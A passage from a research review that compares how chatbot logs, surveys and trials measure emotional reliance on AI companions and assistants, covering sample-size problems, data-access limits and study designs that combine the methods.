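| Platform | Plausible for the total amount of reliance; can't explain the results within ChatGPT | Users of companion apps who are no more attached than similar users of general assistants |
| Selection | Good evidence that it occurs; unknown size | A trial in which people assigned to longer use become lonelier than people assigned to shorter use |

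The findings don't contradict each other, because emotional conversations are spread unevenly across users and because the share of conversations that are emotional differs from the share of users who have them. This explanation doesn't depend on whether chatbots harm people, and it would hold even if every published percentage were exactly right. A company could truthfully report that 2.9% of conversations are emotional while a third of its users have had one and a few have them every day.

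The log figures may understate reliance because of the content they count and the platforms they cover, but we can only guess by how much. For example, practical dependence could be common and mostly harmless, while dedicated companion chatbots could involve fewer people but affect them more.

Selection affects whether heavy use should be called risky, but it has little to do with why emotional conversations are rare. If selection accounts for the whole link with loneliness, long hours with a chatbot are a sign that someone may be struggling, much as frequent visits to a doctor are a sign of illness. If it accounts for only part of the link, the hours themselves also do some harm, which could be anywhere from trivial to serious. The current evidence is compatible with either.

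## What logs, surveys and trials can and cannot detect

No single method can show both how many people rely on a chatbot emotionally and whether long use makes them lonelier. The table shows what each method can detect when researchers use it well.

| Method | How common reliance is | Who is affected | Change over time | Life outside the chat | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of single conversations | Share of conversations only | No | For the whole service, not for one person | Only what users mention | No |
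| Logs linked by user | Share of people who show signs | By pattern of use, with few personal details | Yes, on one service | Only what users mention | Not unless the company varies something at random |
| Surveys | Share of people, if the sample is representative | Yes | Only if repeated | Yes, as people report it | No, though repeated surveys can show which change came first |
| Randomised trials | No | Only groups with enough participants | Yes, until the trial ends | Yes, if researchers ask | Yes, for whatever they assigned |

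Linked logs record a person's chatbot use on only one service. If she stops telling ChatGPT about her evenings and tells a companion app instead, she would seem to become less reliant in OpenAI's records. Trials can't measure how common reliance is because the researchers influence how much people use the chatbot, and the participants are volunteers.

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks after a 14-day break from AI, participants reported spending much less time on it than the comparison group did. But ChatGPT records from the 326 participants who agreed to share them showed no significant difference. The records cover fewer people and only one chatbot, so the reports may still be right. Or people who had just been paid to stop using AI may have overestimated how much they had changed.

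Repeated surveys also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and approached them again about a year later, when 439 (37%) responded. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, apparently through less contact with people. The researchers adjusted for differences between those who returned and those who didn't, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. People who had become very isolated or had lost interest in chatbots might have ignored the second survey.

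### Why a trial can miss rare cases

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment. At that rate, a random sample of 981 users, the number who finished the ChatGPT trial, would include about 1.5 such people. The chance that it would include none is

$$(1-0.0015)^{981} \approx 0.23$$

or 23%. Even if two or three took part, researchers couldn't learn much by comparing them across nine conditions. They would need nearly 67,000 participants to expect 100 heavily attached people.

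If a chatbot made 1% of participants a full point lonelier, the average would rise by only 0.01 points, and a trial could easily miss it. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77. With that much variation, a simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 186,000 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adjusting for starting scores would reduce the number, but probably only to tens of thousands.

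Researchers could do better by counting the people who became much lonelier. Suppose 2% of people would become a full point lonelier during the trial without the chatbot, and 3% would with it. About 7,600 participants would then be enough. That is far more than any trial has had so far, but a large company could recruit them.

Screening can remove the people of most interest before a study starts. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of mental health chatbots that imitate the user, excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts or was struggling to manage severe mental health problems. Only 271 of the 1,300 people screened were eligible, though other rules, such as requiring English as their main language, also excluded some. The precaution is sensible, but the study can't show how the chatbot affects the people who were excluded.

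Even low dropout can matter when the cases are this rare. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, 208 of the 2,028 participants dropped out. At a rate of 0.15%, about three participants would have been heavily attached, and all three could have been among those who left.

### Why logs miss harm

Suppose a man cancels dinner with his sister to keep talking to a chatbot about a television series. The transcript doesn't show the cancelled dinner or how he feels a month later, so even a perfect classifier couldn't detect the harm.

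Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to one transcript at a time in their study of Claude, and they often couldn't observe users' values or later actions. They therefore mainly rated a conversation's potential for harm rather than harm itself.

Linking a person's conversations can recover some of the missing context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system for detecting risks that become clear only across separate conversations. A request that looks harmless may be alarming if the user hinted at violence the day before. A specially trained model records such earlier signs in short factual notes called safety summaries. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

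In internal tests involving several conversations, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to users. The system tested doesn't cover emotional reliance, and OpenAI mentions only biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions.

Adapting this system to emotional reliance would be difficult. One earlier remark about suicide can change the meaning of a later question, but reliance may consist of hundreds of ordinary conversations that contain nothing to include in a safety summary. OpenAI would have to track how often and at what hours people talked to ChatGPT, perhaps for months. This would mean monitoring many people who were in no danger to find a few who might need help.

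### Who can check the findings

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the logs and decide what counts as an affective conversation or heightened attachment. Outside researchers can criticise a definition if the company publishes it, but they generally can't apply a different one to the same conversations. OpenAI released the wording of the classifiers from its 2025 study, so others can run them on conversations they obtain elsewhere.

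Trials are easier for outsiders to repeat, but companies may be involved in them too. Four of the 11 researchers on the ChatGPT trial worked for OpenAI, which also supplied the accounts. OpenAI's involvement doesn't make the results wrong. The researchers registered their main questions in advance, and they reported a link between heavy use and loneliness, which was unfavorable to the company. Kirk and colleagues didn't need any company's permission because they used a model that anyone can download.

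The companies have good reasons to restrict access to conversations. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and suicidal thoughts, and they can sometimes be recognised even after their names are removed. Phang and colleagues also argue that users should knowingly consent to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. This would rule out secretly making ChatGPT warmer for half its users to see whether they become lonelier.

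Companies could fill some gaps in the published research without revealing anything about individual users. For example, OpenAI could publish the error rates of its attachment classifier, and Anthropic could publish its sampling rate. Outsiders could then judge the companies' figures much better without seeing any conversations.

Some outside researchers can now work with company data, but only on narrow terms. In June, OpenAI (2026) invited proposals for its Economic Research Exchange, which offers a \$25,000 grant, a monthly payment for an assistant and access to approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers control their study design and analysis but must coordinate publication with OpenAI, which says it will never share conversation data with them. The topics are economic, and the closest to emotional reliance is household welfare, which includes how people use their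 time.

Applicants to OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* state on the form whether their project needs to link usage data to outside data. A similar scheme for wellbeing could let researchers compare hours of use with questionnaire answers without reading any messages. It could also let them follow people over time, which Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers does not yet allow.

Free use of a chatbot doesn't provide this kind of access. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a programme for mathematics and the sciences in general, not for people who study AI itself. A psychologist could use it to analyse her own survey, but not to find out how other people use ChatGPT.

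European law may give researchers stronger rights. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had classified an AI chatbot this way. OpenAI has four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Its new duties include reducing negative effects on users' mental wellbeing, Euronext reports.

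From January 2027, researchers approved by regulators will be able to request data to study such risks and judge OpenAI's response to them, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). It is unclear how much this will help research on emotional reliance, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might get data about searches but not about the conversations in which people become attached.

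*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people, who had requested them under European data protection law and also answered a survey. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI used to check its topic labels. Researchers who relied on WildChat alone would see far fewer of the long exchanges in which attachment might show.

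Donors still choose whether to take part and sometimes which conversations to share. Someone ashamed of a romance with a chatbot might never donate those chats. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, but kept only 145 after removing very short ones and roleplay unrelated to the user's real identity.

### Designs that join the methods

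Researchers have linked donated conversations to questionnaire answers from users of companion apps as well as ChatGPT. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and offered \$20 to those who also shared their chat histories. The 237 who did, about one in five, supplied 464,687 messages.

The researchers had survey answers from everyone, so they could estimate which kinds of people were more likely to donate and adjust for this with a Heckman correction. The correction works best when some factor, such as how easily a person can export the files, affects the decision to donate but has no direct effect on wellbeing. Without such a factor, it depends heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model.

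Companies can collect linked data more easily because they can put questionnaires inside the product. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports a four-week study of new users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Users agreed to let researchers analyse their data and could answer short questionnaires in the app every two weeks. The analysis included only people who answered both at the start and in the fourth week, so it would miss anyone who abandoned Ash after a few days because it made them feel worse. The study also had no randomly assigned comparison group.

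Linked data would be more useful for studying emotional reliance if researchers deliberately recruited heavy users, as Phang and colleagues recommend. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recruited people who said that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and obtained usable chat logs from 19. Such logs can show in detail how a conversation went wrong, but not how often this happens or why other heavy users come to no harm. A larger study should therefore also recruit people who use chatbots just as much and feel fine.

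Finding enough heavily attached users to study would be hard without a company's help. If 0.15% of users are heavily attached, researchers would have to screen about 200,000 to find 300. OpenAI could instead invite the people who spend the most time on ChatGPT, which would also avoid telling someone that a classifier had labelled them emotionally dependent, perhaps wrongly.

To find out whether long use harms these people, researchers could send a random half of them reminders to take breaks. If the reminders affect loneliness only by changing how long people use the chatbot, then a comparison of the two full groups gives

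$$\text{effect of one minute a day} = \frac{\text{difference in average loneliness}}{\text{difference in average daily minutes}}$$

Suppose reminders reduce average chatbot use from 60 minutes a day to 50, and the group that receives them ends up 0.02 points less lonely. The estimate would then be that each extra minute of daily use adds 0.002 points of loneliness. This estimate applies to people who cut their use when reminded, who may not be the most dependent. It would also be misleading if the reminder suggested calling a friend, because the call itself might make people less lonely.

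Such a trial would have to be large because many people would ignore the reminders. If one person in five responds, the average effect is a fifth as large as if everyone did, and researchers need about 25 times as many participants to detect it.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to this design in 2026, though they paid people to stop using AI completely. They collected questionnaires and used their blocking software to check participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from other devices. Of the people who finished the 14-day condition, 81% complied fully.

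Participants could earn a bonus for avoiding AI, \$80 in the 14-day group and \$5.71 in the one-day group, and this difference may have affected who stayed in the trial. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers found similar results after adjusting for the difference in dropout. But they did not select participants for emotional reliance, and only 3.2% of the conversations they collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

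The registry entry for *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, a study led from the Paris School of Economics, describes a survey and a trial scheduled for 5 January to 28 February 2026. The researchers planned to measure AI use and loneliness in a representative sample of the French population, then randomly assign some participants to have personal conversations with AI every day for 28 days. The survey could show how loneliness varies with ordinary use, and the trial could show the effect of asking people to talk to AI more. However, a representative sample would again include very few people who are already heavily attached to chatbots, and the trial wouldn't show whether those people would benefit from using them less.
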